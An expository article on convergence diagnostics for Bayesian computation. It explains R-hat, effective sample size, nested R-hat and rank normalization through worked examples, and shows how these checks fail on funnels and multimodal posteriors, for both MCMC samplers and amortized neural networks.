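# Convergence diagnostics and the auditing of explicit samplers and amortized inference networks

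## Explicit samplers, amortized networks and what an audit must establish

Convergence diagnostics are statistical checks on the computations behind Bayesian inference. In Bayesian inference, an analyst states how probable each value of an unknown quantity is before seeing the data, then revises those probabilities using Bayes' rule. In most realistic problems, statisticians can't apply the rule exactly, so they approximate the result by computer.

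An explicit sampler is an algorithm that moves through the possible values step by step and starts again for each new dataset. An amortized network is a neural network that is trained once on simulated examples and then returns an approximate answer for any new dataset almost at once. Statisticians have long had tools for checking samplers, including R-hat and effective sample size, which they compute from the sampler's output, and simulation-based calibration, which tests a whole procedure on simulated data. People often say that these tools make a sampler's errors checkable but that a network's errors are not, and whether this is true depends on the kind of error and on what each tool can detect.

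### Posterior and target density

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, introduce the subject with a thrown ball. Somebody throws the ball at an unknown angle θ, always with the same force, and an observer measures the distance x. A varying tailwind and some measurement noise mean that the same angle gives a different distance each time. The prior, p(θ), is the probability of each angle before the measurement. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of measuring x if the angle was θ. The posterior, p(θ | x), is the probability of each angle given the measured distance, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

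p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The numerator, likelihood times prior, is the target density. The denominator is the normalizing constant, which is the target density added up over every possible angle. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only three angles are possible and the ball went 13 metres. The calculation below uses invented numbers for the prior and the likelihood.

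| Angle | Prior | Likelihood of 13 m | Target density | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.571 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| 65° | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.381 |

Dividing the target densities by their sum, 0.105, gives the last column. The posterior has two modes, which are regions of high probability separated by a region of low probability. This is because a low throw or a high throw could have gone 13 metres, while a throw at 45° would probably have gone farther.

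Computing the normalizing constant takes one addition with three angles, but with many continuous unknowns it takes a high-dimensional integral, which is usually infeasible. An explicit sampler needs only the target density at individual points, which may still be easy to compute. Even this density is not always available. Deistler and colleagues point out that some scientific simulators contain thousands of hidden random variables, so their likelihood cannot be evaluated even though the simulators can be run forward.

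### One step of a sampler

The best-known explicit samplers are Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods. A Markov chain is a random walk in which the next position depends only on the present one. MCMC builds the walk so that, in the long run, the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability.

The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, set out with short proofs, does this in two moves. From the current position θ, the program first draws a proposal θ′ from some convenient distribution q(θ, θ′), for example a small random shift. It then accepts the proposal with probability

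α(θ, θ′) = min[1, u(θ′) q(θ′, θ) / (u(θ) q(θ, θ′))]

where u is the target density. If it rejects the proposal, the chain stays where it is and counts the same position again. The normalizing constant would appear above and below the line, so it cancels. When proposals are symmetric, meaning that a shift and its reverse are equally likely, the two q terms cancel as well. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) states what remains in plain terms: the chain always accepts a move to higher probability, and accepts a move to lower probability with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

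This rule ensures a property called detailed balance. Suppose a very large number of chains are already spread over the three angles in the posterior's proportions. A chain at 25° or 65° proposes 45° half the time and otherwise stays put, while a chain at 45° proposes each of the other two angles half the time. A proposed move from 25° to 45° is accepted with probability 0.005/0.060, or one in twelve, so the share of all chains making that move in one step is 0.571 × ½ × 1/12, about 0.024. A proposed move from 45° to 25° is always accepted, so the share moving that way is 0.048 × ½, also about 0.024. Moves between 65° and 45° balance in the same way, so each angle gains as many chains as it loses, and the chains remain in the posterior's proportions after the step.

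The general proof works the same way. The flow from θ to θ′ is proportional to u(θ) q(θ, θ′) α(θ, θ′), and substituting the formula for α reduces this to the smaller of u(θ) q(θ, θ′) and u(θ′) q(θ′, θ). Swapping θ and θ′ doesn't change that expression, so the flows between each pair of points cancel and the posterior stays unchanged.

Detailed balance guarantees only that a chain that already has the right distribution keeps it. A real chain starts at one point, so a further argument has to show that it reaches the right distribution and how soon. In the three-angle example, a chain that starts at 25° takes fifty steps on average to first reach 65°. If the target density at 45° were a thousand times smaller, the average would be about 48,000 steps, even though the rule would be just as correct and the posterior at the two ends would be almost the same.

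Sequential Monte Carlo, a relative of MCMC, moves a population of draws, called particles, through a series of distributions from an easy one, such as the prior, to the posterior (Dai, Heng and colleagues, 2020, *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers*). At each stage, the program weights the particles by how well they fit the next distribution, discards those with low weights, duplicates those with high weights, and shifts the resulting particles with MCMC steps.

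### Training a network on simulated data

An amortized network never takes a walk of this kind. Its makers draw an angle from the prior, run the simulator at that angle, and store the pair of angle and distance; Deistler and colleagues collect 1,000 such pairs for the ball. The network takes a distance x as input and outputs a probability distribution over angles, written q(θ | x). Training adjusts the network's weights to make the following quantity small:

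L = E[−log q(θ | x)]

The expectation is over simulated pairs and is estimated in practice by an average over the training set. The penalty for a pair is large when the network gave low probability to the angle that produced the throw.

The three-angle example shows why this pushes the network towards the posterior. Among simulated throws of 13 metres, 57 per cent come from 25°, 5 per cent from 45° and 38 per cent from 65°. A network that outputs exactly these proportions has an average penalty of 0.83 on such throws. One that spreads its probability evenly has a penalty of 1.10, and one that puts 98 per cent on 25° and 1 per cent on each of the others has a penalty of 1.99. No output has a lower average penalty than the true posterior. The penalty here is larger for missing a mode than for spreading probability evenly. Consistent with this, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) observe in *Amortized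 Bayesian Workflow* that a network with too little training tends to spread its probability too widely.

In general, L equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the network's output, averaged over datasets. This divergence measures mismatch and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Deep inference of simulated strong lenses in ground-based surveys* (2025) explains that a sufficiently flexible network therefore converges to the true posterior as the number of simulations goes to infinity. But actual networks have limited flexibility and finite training sets. Because L is an average, common datasets dominate it, so a network can score well overall and still be badly wrong on a rare kind of dataset.

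After training, the user feeds in a real measurement and gets an approximate posterior in one pass, often within milliseconds. The ball network gives different distributions for 13, 15 and 16 metres without new simulations. Many such networks are normalizing flows, which turn a simple distribution into a complicated one through a chain of reversible transformations. Because the transformations are reversible, the network can both produce draws and compute the probability density of each one. Other designs produce draws easily, but their densities take a lot of computation to evaluate.

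Amortized networks are attractive because they are fast. Li and colleagues estimated that running MCMC separately on each of the tens of thousands of datasets in their four applications would take about ten days on a graphics processor.

### Three kinds of error

A posterior that comes out of either program can mislead for three separate reasons.

The model may be wrong. If a gust carried the ball farther than any simulated wind could, or if the thrower threw it backwards, no angle in the prior explains the measurement, and even a perfect calculation gives the posterior for the wrong model. Checks on the computation don't detect this error. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about a more ordinary mistake. If a program runs correctly but encodes a different model from the one intended, the convergence diagnostics will look fine.

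The inference may be biased, meaning that the program's draws come, on average, from a distribution other than the exact posterior of the stated model. For MCMC the usual cause is the starting point, whose influence fades as the chain runs. A network's bias comes from its training and is already fixed when the network is used, so taking more draws reduces the random error but not the bias.

Finally, there may be too few draws. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, illustrate the resulting noise with data from an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school. They ran MCMC five times to estimate how long patients took to recover. With 4,000 draws per run, the posterior median was 1.85 days every time. With 40 draws, it varied between 1.79 and 1.86 days. This variation makes no medical difference, since the posterior ranged from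 about 1.6 to 2.1 days. That range comes from the limited information about recovery in two weeks of school records, so more computation would not narrow it.

Inference error, the gap between the computed posterior and the exact one, consists of bias and noise. For an average over draws, such as a posterior mean, the expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Variance can be estimated from the draws, but according to Margossian and Gelman no good estimator of the bias exists, so practitioners have to look for indirect signs that it has become small. Most of the difficulty in auditing either kind of program comes from this lack of a direct measure of bias.

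Model error and inference error are also harder to separate for networks than for samplers, because a fault in the model can cause a network's inference to fail too. A sampler that runs long enough still finds its model's posterior, however useless, when the model can hardly explain a measurement. A network's training included nothing like that measurement, and Deistler and colleagues warn that its output may then be erratic and correspond to no sensible posterior. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, likewise describe accuracy and stability declining when the process that generates the data departs from the training conditions.

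### The case for the sampler

Li and colleagues state the common view that amortized inference lacks the powerful diagnostics and guarantees that come with MCMC. The fuller argument is that a sampler leaves records an auditor can use, while a network leaves only an answer. Those records are the sampler's code, its random seeds, the path of every chain and the target density at each point, all produced for the user's specific question. With them, an auditor can rerun the calculation, extend it, or start it somewhere else.

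The sampler's record is quite detailed. In version 2.30 of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian computation, an output file begins with the full configuration, including the seed. It then has one row per draw, with the parameter values, the logarithm of the target density and details of the step. By default the file omits the warm-up, the early stretch in which the chain is still moving away from its starting point, so an auditor can examine it only if someone chose to save it.

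A sampling run is hard to repeat exactly. Stan's developers promise identical results only if the software versions, compiler, operating system, hardware, seed, chain number, starting point and data all match. Version 2.35 changed the default random number generator, so a seed from an earlier version now produces unrelated draws. Exact repetition is a weak test anyway, because it would reproduce any bias in the original result. A rerun with a new seed and a distant starting point is more informative, since a different answer would reveal a problem.

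Rerunning a network does little to show whether its output is right, because the same weights and data give the same distribution again. Training a second network from scratch is much more work than starting another chain. But the record argument is too strong in one respect. The model defines the target density independently of the sampler, so wherever that density can be computed, an auditor can compute it at a network's draws as well as at a sampler's.

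The same choice of method arises in some AI safety proposals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, for example, would use a neural network to estimate a posterior over theories of the world, then use the network's probabilities to judge whether an action is too dangerous to allow. An undetected inference error could then lead to a harmful decision.

### Two questions to ask of any check

A check can assess the posterior for one dataset or average performance over many. Somebody who has measured one throw of 13 metres wants to know whether the posterior for 13 metres is right. A test over a thousand simulated throws gives an average, in which errors in opposite directions on different throws can cancel. That average is still useful, particularly for a network that will process thousands of datasets, but it doesn't show whether the posterior for a particular dataset is right.

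Passing a check nearly always means only that the check found no error, not that the posterior is accurate. Deistler and colleagues note that a program that ignores the data and returns the prior passes the standard calibration checks. Margossian and Gelman raise a similar concern about samplers, where every chain may settle in the same mode and so agree with the others on a wrong answer.

The answers to the two questions are independent. A posterior predictive check, for example, runs the simulator on draws from the computed posterior and compares the results with the actual data, so it concerns that specific dataset. But a computed posterior that put all its probability on 25° would pass easily, because throws at 25° tend to land near 13 metres, even though it would miss the 38 per cent of the probability that belongs at 65°.

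## How R-hat and effective sample size test a set of chains

R-hat and effective sample size both assess a sampler's results on a single dataset, using only its draws. R-hat tests for signs of bias by comparing chains that started in different places. Effective sample size measures how much random noise remains in an average over the draws, assuming the bias is already negligible, so analysts check R-hat first.

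### Spread between chains and spread within them

Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced R-hat in 1992. To compute it, an analyst runs several chains on the same posterior from different starting points, discards the warm-up, and divides the spread of the pooled draws by the spread within chains. If every chain has moved through the whole posterior, all of them have about the same average and spread, so pooling doesn't widen the spread and R-hat is close to 1. If the chains are still in different places, the pooled draws spread more widely than those of a typical single chain, and R-hat is above 1.

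The version now in use, split R-hat, starts by cutting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains. Suppose this gives M half-chains of N draws each. For one quantity of interest, such as the throwing angle, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, define two variances:

W = the average of the M variances within the half-chains

B = N × the variance of the M half-chain means

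They combine these into an estimate V of the posterior variance, and R-hat follows:

V = W × (N − 1)/N + B/N

R-hat = √(V/W)

The factor N puts B on the same scale as W. The mean of N independent draws has 1/N the variance of a single draw, so if the draws are independent and the chains agree, B is close to W and R-hat is close to 1. Correlation between successive draws makes B larger, but B/N still shrinks towards zero as the chains lengthen. If the chains are centred on different values, B/N doesn't shrink towards zero, because more draws only make the estimates of those centres more precise.

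For example, four chains of 1,000 draws might each have a standard deviation of 1, with three centred on 0 and one on 0.5. Splitting them gives eight half-chains of 500 draws. Ignoring small random errors, six have a mean of 0 and two have a mean of 0.5. The overall mean is 0.125, so the variance of the eight means, B/N, is (6 × 0.125² + 2 × 0.375²)/7, or 0.0536. W is 1, so V is 0.998 + 0.0536 = 1.0516, and R-hat is about 1.025. This is below the threshold of 1.1 that goes back to Gelman and Rubin's 1992 paper, but above the threshold of 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues now recommend.

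The same arithmetic for other shifts shows how much the choice of threshold matters.

| Shift of one chain, in standard deviations | Split R-hat | At 1.1 | At 1.01 | Error in the pooled mean if the other three chains are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.006 | passes | passes | 0.06 |
| 0.33 | 1.011 | passes | fails | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 1.025 | passes | fails | 0.13 |
| 1.00 | 1.101 | fails | fails | 0.25 |

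Vehtari and colleagues found the same limits by simulation. Split R-hat detected shifts of about a third of a standard deviation or more with a threshold of 1.01, but only shifts of a full standard deviation or more with a threshold of 1.1.

### Why analysts split the chains and start them far apart

Without splitting, R-hat can miss chains that are still drifting. If one chain climbs steadily from low values to high ones while another descends over the same range, their averages and spreads match, so the original R-hat is 1 although neither chain has settled. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), which compares MCMC with faster approximations, gives an example in which R-hat is 1 and split R-hat is 1.56. Splitting reveals the drift because the two halves of a drifting chain have different means. Vehtari and colleagues ran simulations in which all four chains shared the same trend. With a threshold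 of 1.01, split R-hat detected trends that made up at least 2 per cent of the total variance. With a threshold of 1.1, it detected only those that made up at least 30 per cent.

Starting the chains far apart serves a similar purpose. Chains that start close together can agree simply because none has moved far yet, whereas chains that start much farther apart than the width of the posterior can agree only after losing most of the influence of their starting points. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, and Margossian and Gelman suggest drawing the starting points from the prior, which is usually wider than the posterior. They also warn that extreme starting points lengthen the warm-up and, in models that involve differential equations, can put chains in regions where each step takes a very long time to compute.

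### Why the threshold fell from 1.1 to 1.01

Gelman and Rubin interpreted R-hat as the factor by which the estimated spread might still shrink if the chains ran forever, so a value of 1.1 meant that running them longer would reduce the estimate only slightly. But early in a run, all the chains can move towards the centre of the posterior, and they may spread out again only later. R-hat can therefore dip below 1.1 well before the chains converge. Vehtari and colleagues found that it dips below 1.01 too early much less often.

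Vats and Knudson (2020) show in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* that for m chains, R-hat is approximately √(1 + m/ESS), where ESS is the effective sample size. An R-hat of 1.1 therefore corresponds to an ESS of about 5m, so a run can pass that threshold with the equivalent of about five independent draws per chain. In one of their examples, three short chains gave an R-hat of 1.0053 while the estimated distribution was still far from the true one. They also checked 100 randomly chosen papers from 2017 that cited Gelman and Rubin, and found that 43 used a threshold of 1.1 and another 10 used a looser one.

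### How many independent draws a chain is worth

Successive draws from a chain resemble each other, so a thousand of them contain less information about the posterior mean than a thousand independent draws would. The autocorrelation at lag t, written ρₜ, is the correlation between draws that are t steps apart. For S draws in total, the effective sample size is

ESS = S / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

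A standard example is the autoregressive process AR(1), in which each draw is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new random noise. If the fraction is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 at lag one, 0.81 at lag two and 0.9ᵗ at lag t. These correlations add up to 9, so the denominator is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, and 4,000 draws carry as much information as 4,000/19, or about 210, independent ones. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least 400, which would require about 7,600 draws in total across the chains.

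The figure of 400 comes from practical experience and simulations. It gives each of the eight half-chains an average of 50 effective draws, which Vehtari and colleagues regard as the minimum for estimating variances and autocorrelations reliably. It also roughly matches the R-hat threshold, since Vats and Knudson's formula gives √(1 + 8/400), or about 1.01, for eight half-chains and an ESS of 400.

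A program has to estimate the autocorrelations from the draws, and the estimates at long lags are mostly noise. The usual method adds the autocorrelations at neighbouring lags in pairs and stops when the sum of a pair is no longer positive. Vehtari and colleagues also account for disagreement between chains by dividing by the pooled variance V instead of W. When the chains are centred on different values, the estimated correlation then stays above zero at every lag. In the example with one shifted chain, it would level off at about 1 − 1/1.025², or 0.05, which lowers the ESS even if the draws within each chain are independent. When chains are stuck in separate modes, the ESS falls to roughly the number of modes found.

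Each quantity has its own ESS, even when all of them are estimated from the same draws. Suppose the fraction in the AR(1) process is −0.5, so that a draw above the mean tends to precede one below it. The errors partly cancel, and the denominator of the ESS is 1 − 2/3, or one third. The mean of 4,000 draws is then as precise as the mean of 12,000 independent ones. But if the noise is normal, the squares of the draws are positively correlated, with a correlation of 0.25 between neighbors, and the ESS for the average square is only 2,400. Stan's default sampler often produces draws like these when the posterior is close to a normal distribution.

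### From effective sample size to standard error

The Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE) is the typical random error in an estimate that comes from using a finite number of draws. For a posterior mean it is

MCSE = posterior standard deviation / √ESS

In the AR(1) example with a fraction of 0.9, the standard error is 0.069 posterior standard deviations, compared with 0.016 for 4,000 independent draws. By the same formula, an ESS of 100 gives a standard error of 0.1 posterior standard deviations, and reducing it to 0.01 requires an ESS of 10,000.

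In Margossian and Gelman's influenza runs, the 4,000-draw runs had an estimated ESS of about 2,500 to 2,800, and the 40-draw runs had about 20. The posterior standard deviation of the recovery time was about 0.15 days, so the formula gives a standard error of about 0.003 days for the long runs and 0.035 days for the short ones. These errors are consistent with the scatter of the medians in the two sets of runs.

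R-hat was much less stable than the estimates across the five short runs. Its values were 1.22, 1.08, 0.95, 1.06 and 0.98, although longer experiments had already shown that the warm-up was long enough. An analyst would have rejected three of the runs, even though all five gave medically adequate answers. Checking an estimate may therefore require more draws than producing it.

For a quantile, such as the lower end of a 90 per cent interval, the standard error depends on how precisely the draws estimate the probability of falling below it. If the ESS for the 5 per cent quantile is 400, the standard error of that probability is √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 0.011, so the reported 5 per cent quantile could easily be the 4 or 6 per cent quantile. Vehtari and colleagues convert this range of probabilities into a range of parameter values by sorting the draws and reading off the values at those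 probabilities.

The MCSE covers only noise, so a small value doesn't rule out bias.

### Unequal variances and heavy tails

For many years split R-hat had two further weaknesses, which Vehtari and colleagues demonstrated in 1,000 replications with four chains of 1,000 draws each. In one test, they gave one chain a third of the variance of the others, as if it had never explored the tails of the posterior. In the other, all the chains followed a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite, and one chain was shifted two units to the right of the rest. The older split R-hat missed both problems, staying well below 1.1 in every replication. In control runs, where all four chains had the same distribution, it correctly indicated no problem.

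Both failures follow from the formula. B depends only on the means of the chains, so a chain with the right mean but too little spread adds nothing to it. With the Cauchy distribution, a few enormous draws dominate W, so a shift of two units is negligible by comparison.

Vehtari and colleagues use rank normalization to handle heavy tails. The method sorts the draws from all the chains together, replaces each draw with its rank, and converts the rank to the corresponding value from a standard normal distribution. With 4,000 draws, the middle one becomes 0, the one ranked 3,900th becomes about 1.96, and the largest becomes about 3.6, whether its original value was 10 or 10 million. The usual R-hat formula is then applied to the converted values. Extreme draws can no longer dominate the calculation, and a chain shifted upward still has higher ranks than the others.

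They detect unequal variances by folding the draws. The program replaces each draw with its distance from the overall median, so chains with different spreads end up with different means. Normal draws with a standard deviation of 1 are on average about 0.80 from the median, while draws with a third of that variance are about 0.46 from it. The program rank-normalizes these distances, computes R-hat again, and reports the larger of the two R-hat values.

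In the experiment, the new R-hat detected both faults, but detecting unequal variances depends on the tighter threshold of 1.01. In further simulations, folded R-hat with that threshold detected a chain if its standard deviation was less than three quarters of that of the others. With a threshold of 1.1, the standard deviation had to be less than one quarter of that of the others. The faulty chain in the experiment had a standard deviation 0.58 times that of the others, so it would probably have passed at 1.1.

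The same paper divides effective sample size into two measures. Bulk ESS applies the formula to the rank-normalized draws and measures how well the chains cover the centre of the distribution. Tail ESS is the smaller of the effective sample sizes for the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles. To compute the ESS for a quantile, the program replaces each draw with 1 if it falls below the quantile and 0 otherwise, then measures how slowly that series changes. In a test on 50 independent Cauchy variables, one variable had a tail ESS of only 34 after 4,000 draws. Rewriting the model in terms of thin-tailed variables raised every ESS above 400.

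The improved R-hat compares the centres of the chains and their typical distances from the median, so chains with differently shaped distributions can pass if they match on both. *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) presents a case that both the traditional and the rank-normalized versions miss. It proposes computing R-hat for whether the quantity falls below a given value, repeating this for every possible value, and taking the largest result. This version detected the problem with a threshold of 1.02.

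### Nested R-hat for thousands of short chains

Graphics processors can run thousands of chains at once. With 2,000 chains, one draw from each is enough for a precise average, provided the warm-up has removed the bias. Ordinary R-hat can't confirm that the bias is gone, because it compares averages from individual chains and the average of a very short chain is noisy.

*Nested R-hat* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) separates two sources of variation in the chains' averages. The nonstationary variance comes from the starting points and disappears as the chains converge. The persistent variance is the random variation between chains with the same starting point, and it shrinks only if each chain collects more draws. Ordinary R-hat combines the two. Even after an infinitely long warm-up, it can't be expected to fall below √(1 + 1/E), where E is the effective sample size of a single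 chain, as long as the autocorrelations aren't negative. If each chain contributes 10 effective draws, the limit is about 1.05, so the run fails the 1.01 threshold however many chains there are. In one test with 512 chains, the average over all chains reached the target precision after one draw per chain, but R-hat was still above 1.01 after 1,000 draws per chain.

Nested R-hat solves this by comparing groups of chains, called superchains. All the chains in a superchain start from the same point but use different random numbers. Averaging over the M chains in a superchain divides the persistent variance by M. It leaves the nonstationary variance unchanged, because the chains share a starting point and therefore its influence. With one draw per chain, and enough superchains to estimate the variances well, the statistic is

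nested R-hat = √(1 + 1/M + nonstationary variance / variance within superchains)

The term 1/M is known exactly, so Margossian and colleagues set the threshold at √(1 + 1/M + τ), where τ is the largest ratio the analyst will tolerate in the last term. With 128 chains per superchain and τ = 0.0001, the threshold is about 1.004.

They tested this on six distributions, using 2,048 chains in 16 superchains and warm-ups of 10 to 1,000 steps. If the bias of a passing run is negligible, its squared error should exceed the 95th percentile of the error from fully converged chains about 5 per cent of the time. On the distributions where runs passed, the observed rate approached 5 per cent, though it was sometimes higher. On a distribution with two separate modes, the chains never converged and nested R-hat stayed large. They recommend between 8 and 256 superchains for a run of this size, because two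 superchains can agree by chance early in the run, while 1,024 superchains would contain only two chains each, leaving their averages noisy.

Their theory also explains why the chains should start far apart. In a simplified continuous-time sampler aimed at a standard normal distribution, the influence of the starting point shrinks by a factor of e⁻ᵗ after time t. If the starting points are centred on 10, the average over all the chains at time 2 is still about 1.35 target standard deviations from the true mean of 0. If the starting points have a standard deviation of 10, nested R-hat is about 1.7 and the run clearly fails. If their standard deviation is 0.05, the nonstationary ratio is about 0.00005, which is below the tolerance, so the run passes despite having the same bias.

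### What a pass means

When R-hat is close to 1, the chains no longer differ detectably according to where they started, and they give similar results for the quantities that the analyst monitored. When the ESS is also high, the average of each quantity has little random error as an estimate of its mean under whatever distribution the chains share. A sampler aimed at the wrong distribution can still pass, because B and W are computed from the draws alone, without the target density. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives an example in which chains pass R-hat even though the posterior isn't their long-run distribution. An amortized network with inaccurate output would pass just as easily, because its draws would still be independent of each other.

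R-hat tests only the quantity it is computed for, so two parameters may each have an R-hat of 1 while their product or the frequency of some rare event still differs between chains. Vehtari and colleagues recommend checking convergence for the quantiles an analyst intends to report, because chains often explore the tails more slowly than the centre.

Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, expresses the limitation as an identity. The average squared error of the chains equals the squared error they share plus the average squared disagreement between them:

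average of (error of each chain)² = (average error)² + average of (error of each chain − average error)²

R-hat measures only the disagreement between chains. In the earlier example, three chains had a mean of 0 and one had a mean of 0.5, so the pooled mean was 0.125. If the true mean is 0, the squared errors of the four chain means average 0.0625. The shared part of this is 0.0156 and the disagreement is 0.0469. If the true mean is 0.5, the pooled mean is too low by 0.375 and the shared part is 0.1406, nine times as large, but the disagreement is still 0.0469 and R-hat is still 1.025.

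R-hat therefore doesn't measure the direction or size of a bias. A high value shows that at least one chain is wrong, but not which one. The chains can also share an error of any size and still give a low value. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of convergence diagnostics in general. Comparing chains is still informative in practice, because the shared bias and the differences between starting points often shrink at the same time. The comparison fails when all the chains have difficulty with the same region.

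### The funnel

A funnel-shaped posterior is an example of such a region, and it doesn't need separate modes. In the standard version, named after Radford Neal, one variable sets the scale of the others:

v ~ Normal(0, σ²)

xᵢ ~ Normal(0, eᵛ)

Here the second entry in each bracket is the variance, so each xᵢ has a standard deviation of about 7.4 when v is 4 and about 0.14 when v is −4. A plot of xᵢ against v therefore narrows from a wide mouth to a thin neck as v falls. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) points out that a step size small enough to be stable in the neck is wastefully small in the mouth. Steps that suit the mouth tend to overshoot the neck, so the sampler rarely enters it and can get stuck there when it does.

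Funnels are common in hierarchical models, where data from several groups inform a shared distribution. A classic example models the effect of a coaching programme in eight schools. Each school has its own effect, and the parameter τ (unrelated to the tolerance in nested R-hat) measures how much the effects vary between schools. When τ is small, all eight effects must lie close to their common mean, which forms the neck of the funnel.

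Vehtari and colleagues fitted this model with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method Stan uses by default. It treats the current position as a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high probability, and approximates the ball's path in small steps. With four chains of 1,000 draws, the bulk ESS for τ was 67 and the tail ESS was 82, which clearly indicated a problem. They then ran each chain for 400,000 steps, discarded the first half, and kept every 200th draw from the rest. This time split R-hat and ESS showed no problem, but the posterior mean was still wrong, more than three standard deviations from the estimate they obtained by a more reliable method.

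These are almost certainly Monte Carlo standard errors, not posterior standard deviations, because leaving out part of a distribution can move its mean by three of its own standard deviations only if the missing part holds at least 90 per cent of the probability. The bias may therefore be modest relative to the width of the posterior, but it is well outside the range an analyst would expect from the Monte Carlo standard error.

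All four chains had failed to explore the narrowest part of the funnel, so their draws matched one another but left out that region. Keeping only every 200th draw also hid some of the evidence of this failure. A chain that has difficulty entering a region often stays at one position for many steps, which raises the autocorrelation and pushes the averages of different chains apart. Thinning the draws this heavily mostly removes these pauses from the record.

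Two other checks, rank plots and a count of divergences, still exposed the problem. Each chain's rank plot is a histogram of where its draws rank among all the draws. These histograms should be flat, but here they weren't. Divergences are steps where the simulated path of the ball departs sharply from the true one. They tend to occur where the posterior curves tightly, as it does in the neck.

Rewriting the model gave the more reliable estimate. The sampler drew a standard normal variable for each school, and the program multiplied it by τ and added the common mean to get the school's effect. The model is mathematically the same, but a small τ no longer forces the sampled variables into a narrow range. With this version, every R-hat was below 1.01, every ESS was above 400, and there were no divergences. Rewriting doesn't always help, because the data can make the new variables difficult to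 sample.

Säilynoja and colleagues note that divergences sometimes miss convergence problems, sometimes give false alarms, and have no counterpart in many other MCMC methods. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for hierarchical models, recommends examining R-hat, ESS, divergences and plots of the chains together, since each can reveal a different kind of failure.

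## How the diagnostics fail when a posterior has several modes

To move between separate modes, a chain has to cross a region where the target density is close to zero, and in a run of practical length it may never do so. The funnel had no such gap, although chains had trouble entering one part of it. If every chain has settled in the same mode, R-hat is close to 1 even though the draws leave out the rest of the posterior. If the chains have settled in different modes, R-hat is high, but it would also be high if they were moving badly through a posterior with a single mode, so R-hat alone cannot distinguish the two problems.

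### Two equal modes

Suppose a posterior consists of two equal bell curves centred at −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Midway between them, the density is about 1/134,000 of its value at either peak, so a sampler that takes small steps almost never crosses. An analyst runs four chains, and each stays in the mode where it started.

If two chains are in each mode, splitting each chain in half gives four half-chains with a mean of −5 and four with a mean of +5. The variance of these eight means is 8 × 25/7, or 28.6, while the variance within each half-chain is 1, so R-hat is about √(1 + 28.6), or 5.4. If all four chains are in one mode, the eight means are equal and R-hat is 1.00. When each chain is equally likely to start in either mode, all four end up in the same one one time in eight.

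| Chains in each mode | How often | Split R-hat | Error in the pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 3 in 8 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 in 8 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 and 0 | 1 in 8 | 1.00 | 5 |

In this example, R-hat is highest when the pooled draws are right and lowest when they are most wrong. The effective sample size also does not reveal the error when all the draws come from one mode. With 4,000 nearly independent draws from the mode at +5, the Monte Carlo standard error is 0.016, so the analyst would report a mean of about 5.00, apparently accurate to the second decimal place, when the true mean is 0.

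The high value in the first row is only partly a false alarm. Each chain has explored its own mode well, and the pooled draws are correct, but only because the chains happened to divide equally between two equal modes. The analyst can't tell from the draws that the modes are equal.

### When every chain misses a mode

Running more chains helps if the starting points are spread widely enough. If two modes are equally easy to reach, using eight chains instead of four cuts the chance that all of them land in the same mode from 1 in 8 to 1 in 128. Extra chains help less when a mode is hard to reach. If only 5 per cent of starting points lead to it, four chains all miss it 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴), and the analyst needs 59 chains for a 95 per cent chance that at least one visits it. In practice, the analyst can't calculate how many chains are needed to find an undiscovered mode, because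 the percentage of starting points that lead to it is unknown.

Vats and Knudson obtained a false pass from R-hat on an equal mixture of two normal distributions, one with mean 0 and variance 2 and the other with mean 10 and variance 0.5. They started five chains in the mode at 0, used a Metropolis-Hastings sampler with small steps, and set the R-hat threshold at 1.001625. This threshold is far stricter than 1.01 and, by their formula, requires about 1,500 effective draws. The chains met it after 4,100 steps, before any had found the mode at 10, so their average was near 0 although the true mean is 5.

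A still lower threshold would only have required the chains to agree more closely about the mode at 0. Vats and Knudson got much better results by changing the sampler to take larger steps. The chains then moved between the modes regularly, and only two of 500 single-chain runs stayed trapped.

Roy (2019), in *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, applied a wider range of checks to four chains sampling a two-dimensional distribution with six modes. All four chains started in the same mode and ran for 30,000 steps. R-hat fell below 1.1 for both coordinates within 3,000 steps. Geweke's test, which compares the average of the first tenth of a chain with that of its last half, detected no difference, and the Heidelberger-Welch test, which checks for drift in a chain's running total, detected no drift. Plots of the chains' positions over time also showed no problems.

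The draws were strongly autocorrelated, with an effective sample size of only 412 to 469 per chain. But slow movement through a posterior with one mode could equally explain this, and the total effective sample size was well above the recommended minimum of 400. When Roy instead started two chains in one mode and two in another, the plots immediately showed that the chains disagreed. The sampler and the distribution were the same in both experiments, so the failure became visible only because the starting points changed.

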